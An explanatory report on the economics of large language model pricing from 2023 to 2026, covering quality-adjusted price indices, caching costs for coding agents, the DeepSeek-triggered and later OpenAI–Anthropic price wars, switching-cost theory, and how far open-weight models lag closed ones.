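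The study also used Microsoft Azure's records of each firm's daily use of each model from July 2023 to June 2025. Azure's customers probably include more large, established firms. Azure reportedly processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, about as many as OpenRouter did in most of that year. The closed models on Azure came mainly from OpenAI and xAI, and Azure did not yet sell Anthropic's. Its records are therefore better for measuring how widely a firm spreads its use across models than for showing which leading developer it prefers.

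Neither source covers chat subscriptions. OpenRouter's figures also leave out discounts on repeated text, so the true average price was lower than the published one and may have fallen in 2025 without the figures showing it.

Total business spending on API access rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year, according to a estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Demirer and colleagues cite. Price cuts alone don't seem to explain this. The study's preferred estimate is that when one provider cuts a model's price by 1 percent, use of the model there rises by slightly more than 1 percent, so revenue stays about the same. Some of that extra use also comes from other providers. Better models and new uses probably account for most of the growth. Comparable totals for 2026 are scarce, but developers' own spending indicates the scale. Epoch AI's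 *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, for training and serving together, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Indices for the whole market

Statistical agencies face a similar problem with computers and phones, which improve faster than their prices fall. A common solution is a hedonic index, which estimates how much buyers pay for quality and then removes the part of any price change that better quality explains. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built one from 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. List prices went in at three parts input to one part output. The regression is

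log(price) = *α* + *β* × capability + *δ*ₜ

and the monthly terms *δ*ₜ trace out the price of constant capability.

Between January 2025 and July 2026 the index fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. An index that followed each model's own price fell by 7 percent a year. The average posted price of the models on sale rose by about 7 percent a year, so all of the decline came from better models arriving at similar prices, as in the example with the $10 models. In logarithms, the rise in posted prices added 0.07 to the index and the models' growing capability subtracted 0.58, for a net fall of 0.51.

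The fall was also uneven. Half of it happened in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the data. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026, although its uncertainty interval includes a moderate fall or rise.

A fall of 40 percent a year is much smaller than a 13-fold fall. One reason for the difference is that Zhu counts every listing equally, including many that few people buy. A related index of 56 models with usage data in 2025 fell about 7-fold a year when the models were weighted equally and about 21-fold when they were weighted by use. Zhu's index also starts in 2025, after the steep early falls, and it measures price per token, so it misses savings from models that answer the same question in fewer tokens. Zhu tried to measure cost per task too, but couldn't tell whether it had fallen or risen because the token counts came from only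 one point in time. That attempt covered 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, so it isn't evidence against that estimate.

Zhu's results suggest that everyone's figures may overstate how far the price of real performance has fallen, because cheap models may score well partly because the test questions were in their training data. Of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check for this, six showed signs that newer models may have been trained on the questions. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but it slowed the estimated fall to about 30 percent a year, and in two of the three versions of the calculation the interval around the estimate then included no fall at all.

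*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, by Mingdeng Du of Wuhan University, splits models into three tiers by list price and fits an exponential decline to each. It finds that the price of economy models halves every 1.10 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years, while flagship prices show no clear trend. The paper also finds a break in May 2024 and attributes the price declines after it to competition rather than technology.

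These half-lives are more precise than the data can support. Du compiled 62 prices by hand, and time explains only 19 percent of the variation in economy prices and 31 percent in mid-tier ones. Defining the tiers by price is a more serious problem, because a model that gets cheap enough should drop out of its tier. The half-lives depend on how the paper assigns models to tiers, and it does this inconsistently. Its mid tier covers models from $0.50 to $5 per million input tokens, but its example of a mid-tier decline begins with GPT-4 at $30, which it elsewhere lists as a flagship.

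Du found the break by trying every possible date and keeping the one with the strongest result. The reported probability of 0.005 would be valid only if Du had picked a single date in advance, so it overstates the evidence. Also, only 16 prices come from before the break. GPT-4o and the low-priced DeepSeek-V2 both appeared in May 2024, but GPT-4o was a new model as well as a cheaper one, and a change in trend can't separate the effects of better technology and a new competitor. The paper's safest result is the rough contrast between cheap models, whose list prices fell, and flagships, whose list prices went up and down.

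### Why performance got cheaper

The hopeful argument depends heavily on whether prices fell because costs fell or because sellers gave up profit. Gundlach and colleagues separate the two by looking at open-weight models, whose prices should stay near the cost of serving them. On the science questions, the price of reaching a given score fell 4.6-fold a year among open-weight models, against 5.3-fold among all models. Hardware costs fall by about 30 percent a year, and removing that factor of 1.4 leaves a fall of about 3.2-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that this is close to the rate at which algorithms for training models improve.

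The rest of the fall in price is the difference between all models and open-weight ones, a factor of 1.2 a year on the science questions and 2.5 on competition mathematics. At face value, these factors mean that the ratio of price to serving cost fell by 13 percent a year on the science questions and 60 percent a year on mathematics. Competition therefore mattered, but lower costs explain most of the fall in price on the science questions and about half on mathematics.

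This calculation probably understates the effect of competition. The number of companies on OpenRouter that run models grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. Most of the newcomers offered open-weight models, so margins on those models may have shrunk too. The OECD counts 47 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar work in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024.

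Chips may also have contributed more than the 30 percent figure indicates. A chip has to fetch a model's weights from memory to generate each token, and the speed of that transfer often limits its output more than its arithmetic speed does. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, accounting for memory and the links between chips. Raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

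Number formats matter because so much data has to be moved. At 16 bits per number, a model with 671 billion weights fills about 1,340 gigabytes of memory. At 8 bits it fills 671 gigabytes, and at 4 bits about 336. The smaller versions need fewer chips, and each chip moves less data for every token. Rounding too coarsely makes the answers worse, and two companies that sell the same open-weight model may round its weights differently.

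Smaller models save even more. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one's answers, called distillation, or build a mixture of experts, a model that uses only a few of its parts for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token, which cuts computation about 18-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models offered the best value among open-weight models at higher scores, while conventional designs were cheaper at lower scores. They caution that mixture-of-experts models also tend to be newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

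### Why repeated text dominates a coding agent's bill

A language model keeps no memory between requests. An agent that fixes software works in many short steps, such as reading a file, changing a line and running a test, and at each step it sends the model everything that has happened so far. If it starts with *s* tokens and each step adds *d*, then over *n* steps the model receives

*ns* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

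tokens of input. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps.

Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each of 100 steps adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 500. The model writes only 50,000 tokens but receives 11.9 million, because each step resends all the earlier text. At Fable 5.2's rates of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the session would cost about $97, nearly all of it for text the model has already processed.

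Caching avoids most of this expense because the seller stores the results of processing earlier text and reuses them at the next step. Sellers usually charge about the normal input price to store text but, according to Gundlach and colleagues, around 90 percent less to read it back. In the example, processing 218,000 tokens for the first time costs $1.74, and reading back the other 11.7 million costs $9.35. With $2 for output, the bill drops to about $13. Repeated text still accounts for 71 percent of the bill, and its share grows in longer sessions.

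Gundlach and colleagues could ignore cached tokens on the science questions. Each question stands alone, and there were only about one-twentieth as many cached tokens as other tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, cached tokens were a significant part of the cost. The researchers had no historical cache prices, so they used current ones throughout.

The coding agent in the example uses about 240 input tokens for every output token, whereas Zhu's index assumes three. If a developer halved its price for cached text, the agent's bill would fall by more than a third, but Zhu's index wouldn't change. This is a serious gap because so much of OpenRouter's traffic is programming.

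### Is the best model any cheaper?

The launch prices below are per million input tokens. Most come from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, and the last two are from Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2.

| Model | Date | Input price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $10 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 |
| o1 | late 2024 | $15 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $75 |
| o3 | spring 2025 | $10 |
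| Claude Fable, previous version | 2026 | $10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | $8 |

A token from a leading model costs much less than it did in March 2023, but all of that drop came by May 2024. Since then the price has risen, spiked and partly fallen back. Prices also still differ widely between model tiers. According to the blog essay *commodifying thinking*, an output token from the previous version of Fable cost ten times as much as one from Anthropic's small model, Haiku 4.5.

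The best models have become more expensive to run per task, even though tokens have become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year up to November 2025. The questions stayed the same, so the increase came from larger models and longer reasoning. At the extreme, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. On the science questions, about half of the improvement in scores over time was associated with higher spending.

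So the steep price falls have been for performance that used to be the best, and the steepest for performance that was the best most recently. In the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond, costs fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. A developer can still launch a better model at a high price, but it has little time to charge that price before a much cheaper model, quite possibly its own, does the same work. Tabarrok argues that open-weight rivals threaten the leading developers less than it appears, because those developers are also cutting the cost of every level of performance below the top.

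## What set off the price wars of 2025 and 2026, and what were they about?

The first big price war over language models began in China in May 2024, eight months before DeepSeek became famous elsewhere. DeepSeek started it on May 6 by releasing DeepSeek-V2 at 1 yuan (about 14 cents) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens, when OpenAI was charging $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. On May 15 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, priced its main model at 0.8 yuan per million input tokens. Alibaba cut one model's input price by 97 percent on May 21, and Baidu made two small models free the same day.

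That July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company had priced V2 a little above cost. V2 was cheap to run because it used only 21 billion of its 236 billion weights for each token and stored earlier text in compressed form. Liang said the big companies' models cost far more to run, and he hadn't expected them to match the price at a loss. They did so anyway, much as Chinese internet firms had long lost money to win users. His rivals might disagree, but if he was right, DeepSeek cut prices because its costs were lower, while the big companies did so to gain customers.

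### The DeepSeek shock

DeepSeek released its V3 model on December 26, 2024, and R1 on January 20, 2025. Like OpenAI's o1, R1 reasons at length before it answers. Anyone could download R1, which did about as well as o1 on many mathematics and programming tests and was about 27 times cheaper per token.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | $15 | $60 |
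| DeepSeek-R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3, until February 8, 2025 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3, after February 8, 2025 | $0.27 | $1.10 |

The training cost attracted even more attention than the prices. DeepSeek's technical report put it at $5.576 million for V3, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in the report that this excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded wages, the purchase of the chips and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek later put the cost of that extra training at $294,000. Kannegieter cites analysts who thought the company had spent many hundreds of millions of dollars on hardware alone. The $5.576 million was a fair estimate of the cost of repeating V3's final training run, but many people took it for the total cost of building a company like DeepSeek.

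On January 27, when DeepSeek's app was at the top of the US App Store, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17 percent. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had ever suffered. Investors feared that if a few thousand chips could produce a model this good, AI companies would need far fewer of them. Shares in Nvidia and other chip companies soon rebounded.

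Token prices at the top of the market reacted much less. OpenAI launched o3-mini on January 31 at 63 percent below the price of o1-mini, but it had announced that model before R1 appeared. It left o1's price unchanged, and a month later it launched GPT-4.5 at five times o1's input price. The deep cuts to leading models came later in the year. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3, its best reasoning model, by 80 percent to $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, which it attributed to more efficient software for running the model. In November Anthropic launched its new flagship, Claude Opus 4.5, at $5 and $25, a third of its predecessor's price, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is here*.

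### Two replies, and what happened next

Satya Nadella responded to the shock by saying that cheaper AI would become "a commodity we just can't get enough of." He was invoking the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Total spending on AI will rise only if use grows by more than enough to offset the fall in prices. If the price halves, buyers must more than double their use.

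Business spending on API access more than doubled in the first half of 2025 and kept growing in 2026. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, cites data from Vercel, which passes developers' requests on to many models. By October 2026 Vercel's customers were paying 43.3 percent of the April price per token, but their total spending had risen, so they must have been using at least 2.3 times as many tokens. Woolf attributes the higher spending to models improving faster than their prices fell. This fits Nadella's forecast but doesn't confirm his reason, because better models arrived along with the lower prices and would have increased use anyway.

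Kannegieter pointed out that Nadella's argument does not fully reassure investors, because people may use much more AI without using much more of any one company's. If models become commodities, the money moves to the applications built on them and to the chips and data centres that run them. Microsoft owns data centres, so cheap models could help it even if they hurt OpenAI, in which it had invested heavily.

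In his January 2025 reply, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei estimated that better methods were cutting the cost of training a model to a given level of ability by perhaps a factor of four a year. Matching a model that cost $40 million to train would then cost $10 million a year later. Amodei expected developers not to save the $30 million but to spend the full $40 million on a model that would have cost $160 million a year earlier. He thought smarter models were so valuable that companies would spend as much on training as they could afford. V3's training cost was roughly in line with this trend, since Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars 9 to 12 months earlier.

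Amodei wrote the essay to argue for keeping advanced chips out of China, and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but his forecast has held up well. The steep rise in Anthropic's spending on computing since 2023 fits the forecast, although the published totals don't show how much went toward better models. In *Building abundant intelligence*, published the day after a large price cut in July 2026, OpenAI describes a similar pattern in which cheaper AI leads to wider use, and the revenue funds the next generation of research and computers.

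Amodei's forecast depends on his premise that a smarter model is worth a great deal to the company that trains it. The hopeful argument is that this premise is false in a market full of close substitutes. If that were right, developers would eventually keep some of the savings from cheaper training, or pass them on to customers, instead of spending them on the next model.

### From increases in the spring to cuts in the autumn

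Prices rose at the start of 2026. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on April 23 at $5 and $30, which Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Ships GPT-5.5 as Agentic AI Race Turns Into a Weekly Sprint* puts at roughly double the price of GPT-5.4. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the same rates as Opus 4.6 but cost 30 to 40 percent more per task, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*.

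DeepSeek also started with a high price. When it previewed V4-Pro in April, it blamed the price on "constraints in high-end compute capacity" and predicted a sharp fall once Huawei's new chip systems arrived in the second half of the year, according to Digital Pakistan. The price fell sooner than that, when DeepSeek offered developers a temporary 75 percent discount, which it made permanent on May 22. Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026) compares the new input price of 3 yuan, or 44 cents, with about $5 for GPT-5.5 and 95 cents for Kimi, a model from its Chinese rival Moonshot. DeepSeek didn't say whether a better supply of Huawei chips had made the cut possible, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026). Among other Chinese sellers, Xiaomi cut prices on one family of models by up to 99 percent, and in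 mid-June Tencent's cloud business halved its price for a model made by another company, MiniMax.

In the United States, reports of a price war came before the cuts. On June 10 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was considering drastic price cuts to win customers from Anthropic, according to Christy's Reuters article *OpenAI considers drastic price cuts, anticipating war for users with Anthropic* (2026). A day later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) described a more defensive motive: OpenAI expected Anthropic to cut prices and was preparing to do the same. Both companies expected to go public soon. Google had meanwhile lowered its entry-level AI subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026).

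OpenAI and Anthropic made their main changes over the next five months. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three sizes, with Sol the largest and Luna the smallest.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol, launch price | $5 | $30 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Terra, launch price | $2.50 | $15 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Luna, launch price | $1 | $6 |
| June 30 | Claude Sonnet 5, introductory price | $2 | $10 |
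| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra, cut | $2 | $12 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna, cut | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol, promotional price | $4 | $20 |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |

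Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 prices at the end of that month. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) connects the cut to cheap open-weight models from China, which had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify charging more. Sellers usually wait months before cutting a new model's price, according to Axios, but OpenAI cut Luna's by 80 percent within three weeks of its general release.

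On August 10, Anthropic cancelled its plan to raise the input price of Sonnet 5 to $3 on September 1. OpenAI's lower price for GPT-5.6 Sol was a promotion that would last until at least November 21, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). GPT-6 Sol then launched at half the promotional price, and an OpenAI spokesperson described the new rates as permanent (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026). Anthropic released Opus 5.5 within hours of that launch. A week later, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol, which had disappointed users, with GPT-6.1 Sol. Woolf found the new model comparable to Astra at a fifth of the price.

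Some of the largest savings don't appear in the table because they concern stored text, which makes up most of a coding agent's bill. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had the same main rates as Fable 5 in September but charged 25 cents instead of $1 per million tokens of stored text. The 100-step coding session described in the previous section would have cost about $16.40 on Fable 5 and about $7.60 on Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 lowered the same charge from 50 cents to 20, and Anthropic estimates that it costs about 40 percent less than Opus 5 for typical work, partly because it uses fewer tokens (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*).

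DeepSeek, by contrast, announced higher prices for V4-Pro on August 13, less than three months after its permanent cut, and began to charge twice as much at busy times as at quiet ones. The rates below come mainly from Caixin's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro正式版上线 调用价格大幅上涨* (2026) and DeepSeek's notice (2026) setting the discount for quiet hours. The last column applies them to the same coding session.

| V4-Pro, yuan per million tokens | Stored input | New input | Output | Coding session |
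|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, before the discount | 0.1 | 12 | 24 | 5.0 yuan |
| From May 22 | 0.025 | 3 | 6 | 1.2 yuan |
| From August 16, busy hours | 0.3 | 9 | 27 | 6.8 yuan |
| From August 16, quiet hours | 0.15 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 3.4 yuan |

Running an agent at busy times therefore cost more than five times as much as it had in May. It also cost more than it had at the April price, which DeepSeek had blamed on a shortage of chips.

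By late 2026, prices had begun to rise almost as often as they fell. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) recorded daily prices for every paid model on OpenRouter and found 129 cuts and 123 increases over the month. Half of these changes returned a model to a price from the previous 30 days, and only ten involved closed models. Of the 374 models, 83 percent kept the same price all month.

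### Why a company might sell at a loss

In the simple market described earlier, where identical buyers can switch freely, no seller gains by charging less than it costs to serve a customer. The economist Paul Klemperer showed in the 1980s that this changes when switching takes money or effort. A customer who has learned one product, or built software around it, will put up with a somewhat higher price before leaving, so a seller can gain by taking a loss to win new customers.

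Suppose two identical sellers each spend $100 a year to serve a customer, and switching costs the customer $30. In the second year, a seller can charge its existing customers up to $130, because the rival won't go below $100 and leaving costs another $30. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, that extra $30 is worth $27 in the first year. The sellers compete for new customers until the whole $27 is gone, so the first-year price falls to $73. In general, with serving cost *c*, switching cost *s* and next year's money worth a fraction *δ* of this year's,

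first-year price = *c* − *δs*, second-year price = *c* + *s*.

Each seller loses $27 on a customer in the first year and recovers exactly that much in the second. Looking at either year alone would be misleading, suggesting a ruinous price war in the first or comfortable profits in the second.

Sellers usually have new and existing customers at the same time and have to offer both the same list price. A low price attracts new customers but gives up money that existing ones would have paid. Klemperer concluded in a 1995 survey, *Competition When Consumers Have Switching Costs*, that the temptation to charge existing customers more is usually stronger, so switching costs tend to raise prices overall. But when most buyers are new, as in a fast-growing market, sellers have more reason to keep prices low. An entrant has no existing customers, so it can cut prices hard and force established companies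 to respond. Prices rise again once it has customers of its own. On this theory, AI prices should stay low while the market grows quickly and rise as growth slows.

This turns part of the hopeful argument around. If a company expects to lose *L* in a price war and thinks it has a probability *q* of winning a prize worth *V*, then fighting makes sense only when

*qV* ≥ *L*.

A company that expects to lose $3 billion for a one-in-four chance of winning must think the prize is worth at least $12 billion. The more it is willing to lose at those odds, the larger it must think the prize is. Low prices might therefore mean that developers expect a winner-take-all market, rather than that the market has become a commodity business.

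Switching costs alone don't support that inference. In the $73 example, the two sellers could split the customers equally, and neither would gain much. For one company to take most of the market, winning customers today has to help it beat its rivals later, perhaps because weaker companies run out of money or because customers help the seller improve its product. OpenAI describes a version of the second mechanism in its account of cheaper AI, where it lists user feedback, along with revenue, among the things wider use provides. But a company preparing to sell shares might also cut prices to raise its share price by showing investors fast growth, which it could do without ever dominating the market.

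### Comparing three explanations

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their price cuts as savings passed on to customers. Woolf thinks competition from close substitutes forced prices down. The theory of switching costs suggests that sellers cut prices to attract customers whom they intend to charge more later. A seller could have more than one of these reasons, but they lead to different predictions.

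| Explanation | Prices below serving cost | Cuts to flagship models | Later increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers pass on lower costs | No | Yes, wherever costs fell | Only if costs rise |
| Substitutes force prices down | Rarely, and not for long | Only where a rival is close | Only if rivals charge more or fall behind |
| Sellers are buying future customers | Yes | Yes, if those buyers are likely to stay | Yes, once customers have settled in |

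#### Were the prices below cost?

DeepSeek's R1 was 27 times cheaper than o1 in January 2025, but its price was probably still well above the cost of running it. DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours at the end of February 2025, when serving its models cost $87,072 in chip rental. If every token had sold at R1's price, revenue would have been $562,027, so serving cost about 15 cents for each dollar of list price. Actual revenue was much lower because DeepSeek gave its app away and charged less for V3 and for off-peak use.

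It is harder to tell whether Luna's new price covers the cost of serving it. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that rewritten low-level software recently reduced serving costs by 20 percent and that experiments made token generation over 15 percent more efficient. If both gains apply fully to Luna and don't overlap, they reduce its cost to 0.80 ÷ 1.15, or about 70 percent of what it was. OpenAI cut the price to 20 percent of the original, so the new price covers the cost only if serving Luna took less than about 29 cents of each dollar charged before these changes. DeepSeek's 15 cents shows that such a margin is possible, and OpenAI also mentions other improvements without giving figures, so Luna may well make money. But the reported gains would have justified a price cut of only about 30 percent, and most of the other 50 points probably came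 out of OpenAI's margin.

V4-Pro's price in May is the most likely to have been below cost. An unnamed industry insider told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that DeepSeek was charging not much more than the cost of the electricity (*Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves*, 2026). If so, the price covered almost none of the cost of its chips. The same article quotes a technician who said V4 uses only 27 percent of the computing power of the previous generation, which would make a low price easier to sustain. One anonymous remark is weak evidence, though the August price increase makes it easier to believe.

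Cheaper hardware can't explain the cuts of 2026. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that token prices and the rents for GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, moved in opposite directions during the year. Token prices were the ones that fell. The computing cost of a token is

rent per chip-hour ÷ tokens produced per chip-hour,

so when rents rise, a chip has to produce many more tokens before costs can fall. If rents had gone up 20 percent, for instance, chips would have needed to produce nearly 2.8 times as many tokens to account for the whole drop in Vercel's average price. Some of that drop also came from customers who moved to cheaper models. Higher rents also count against spare capacity as the cause, since few computers can have been idle if companies were paying more to rent them.

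#### Which models got cheaper?

On July 30 OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80 percent and Terra by 20 percent, but did not change the price of Sol. Costs are unlikely to have fallen in that pattern, since OpenAI attributes the cuts to improvements across the whole family, in the models, the software and the way it assigns work to chips. Competition explains the pattern better, because cheap Chinese models were close substitutes for Luna but not for Sol. According to a chart that OpenAI published and Woolf reproduces, V4-Pro would have offered better value than Luna without the cut.

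Three weeks later, after Anthropic had launched Opus 5 at the same input price as Sol and a lower output price, OpenAI ran a promotion that put Sol below Opus 5 on both. In September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol at exactly the price of Claude Sonnet 5, and GPT-6 Luna at less than DeepSeek's off-peak price for its own small model. Companies that were only passing on savings would rarely match their rivals' prices so closely or announce new prices on the same day as them.

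Prices at the top of the market didn't simply fall. Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, cost $10 for input and $50 for output, twice the input price at which Sol had launched less than three months before. OpenAI had also offered a Pro version of GPT-5.5 at $30 and $180. In July the Luna cut had widened the gap between OpenAI's cheapest and most expensive GPT-5.6 models from 5-to-1 to 25-to-1, as PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* points out. By late September the gap between GPT-6 Luna and Astra was 100-to-1. OpenAI probably would not have doubled the input price of its best model during a price war if it thought being best no longer paid.

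Keeping prices that high is harder. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, estimates that mid-tier models offer 90 percent of flagship capability at one-sixth of the cost, and both leading developers soon released cheaper models that came close to their own flagships. Anthropic then cut the price of its flagship in November. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, that the two companies were reducing their own ability to profit by releasing cheaper models, which businesses then moved to, and by cutting the prices of their most expensive ones.

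#### Did prices go back up?

The timing of DeepSeek's price increase resembles the second year in Klemperer's example. The company cut prices in May while it was seeking its first outside investment, completed the round in July at a valuation of 350.8 billion yuan, and raised prices in August. But it was poorly placed to exploit its customers, because V4-Pro is an open-weight model and they could buy it from another company without rewriting much code. After the increase, V4-Pro also cost several times as much as Luna, whose price OpenAI had cut two weeks earlier. We wouldn't expect such a large gap if substitutes were setting the price.

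Scarce computing power explains the new prices better. Charging half as much at night makes sense for a company that is short of chips in the afternoon, but a company that wants to exploit loyal customers has no particular reason to do it. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compares the new scheme to electricity markets. DeepSeek had announced the higher rates for busy hours by July 1, well before the Luna cut, and had complained about a shortage of chips in April. The May discount may still have been an attempt to win users or impress investors, which the company couldn't sustain once demand had grown.

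The American companies have mostly failed to maintain price increases, or haven't tried. Anthropic cancelled the increase it had announced for Sonnet 5. OpenAI's temporary discount on Sol no longer mattered by the time it could expire, because a newer model cost half as much. Both cases suggest competition, since a seller whose customers couldn't easily leave would have let the higher price take effect.

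Google has relied most openly on introductory prices. It launched Gemini 3.6 Flash in July at $1.50 per million input tokens, halved the price within weeks, and gave Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash the same temporary rate, which is due to double on January 1, 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026) reports that Google also scheduled an increase for the more capable Gemini 4 Argon, to $4 and $20 on December 1. If the Flash increase goes ahead and customers stay, that will be the clearest evidence so far that low prices were a way to win customers who would later pay more. If Google backs down, as Anthropic did, it will be because its customers could switch to competitors.

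## Are open-weight models catching up with the best closed ones?

In 2026 most estimates put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The estimates differ because researchers use different tests and rules for deciding when one model has matched another. Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking.

### Turning a gap into months

Researchers measure the lead in months by taking the best open-weight model on a given day and finding when the best closed model was last at that level. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on April 20, 2026. That was higher than GPT-5's 150.0 but lower than Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5. Google's model was already five months old, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. This lag grows by a day every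 day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so Epoch AI averages it over a longer period.

The scores are uncertain, and the plausible range for Kimi K2.6 ran from about 148 to 159. Epoch AI redraws its test results at random many times and recalculates the scores each time. It counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the redraws. By that rule, open models lagged by an average of four months from January to May 2026. The average is six months if the open model's main score has to be higher than the closed model's. The 5 percent rule favors trailing models because a model with a less certain score passes more easily.

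Over the same months, the average gap was 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Converting the gap into time at OpenAI's pace therefore gives a lag twice as long as Epoch AI's main figure, from the same data.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months. The increase to four months is weak evidence that closed models are pulling away, since the earlier figure covers almost three years and the later one only five months. Epoch AI also re-estimates old scores as new results come in. OpenAI's o3 score rose from 144 to 147 between the two analyses, while GPT-5's stayed at 150.

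### Different tests, different lags

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) treats models like students sitting an exam. A model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)),

and CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On its scale, 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro got 800 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro looked level with models that were two months old.

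Some of CAISI's results, in percent, show where the difference comes from.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
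| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that most of the gap comes from the last three tests. CAISI ran only part of the hacking test on V4 Pro and extrapolated the rest. It also scored the puzzles differently from the public leaderboard, and nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench. Brand and Lambert also think that CAISI and Epoch AI test models in too simple a setup, with a basic command line and a fixed token budget. Programmers use models inside products such as Claude Code, and developers train their models to work in them. They read Epoch AI's index as showing a lag that has stayed between three and seven months since DeepSeek-R1. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and cites an Artificial Analysis index on which the gap between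 American and Chinese models has stayed about the same.

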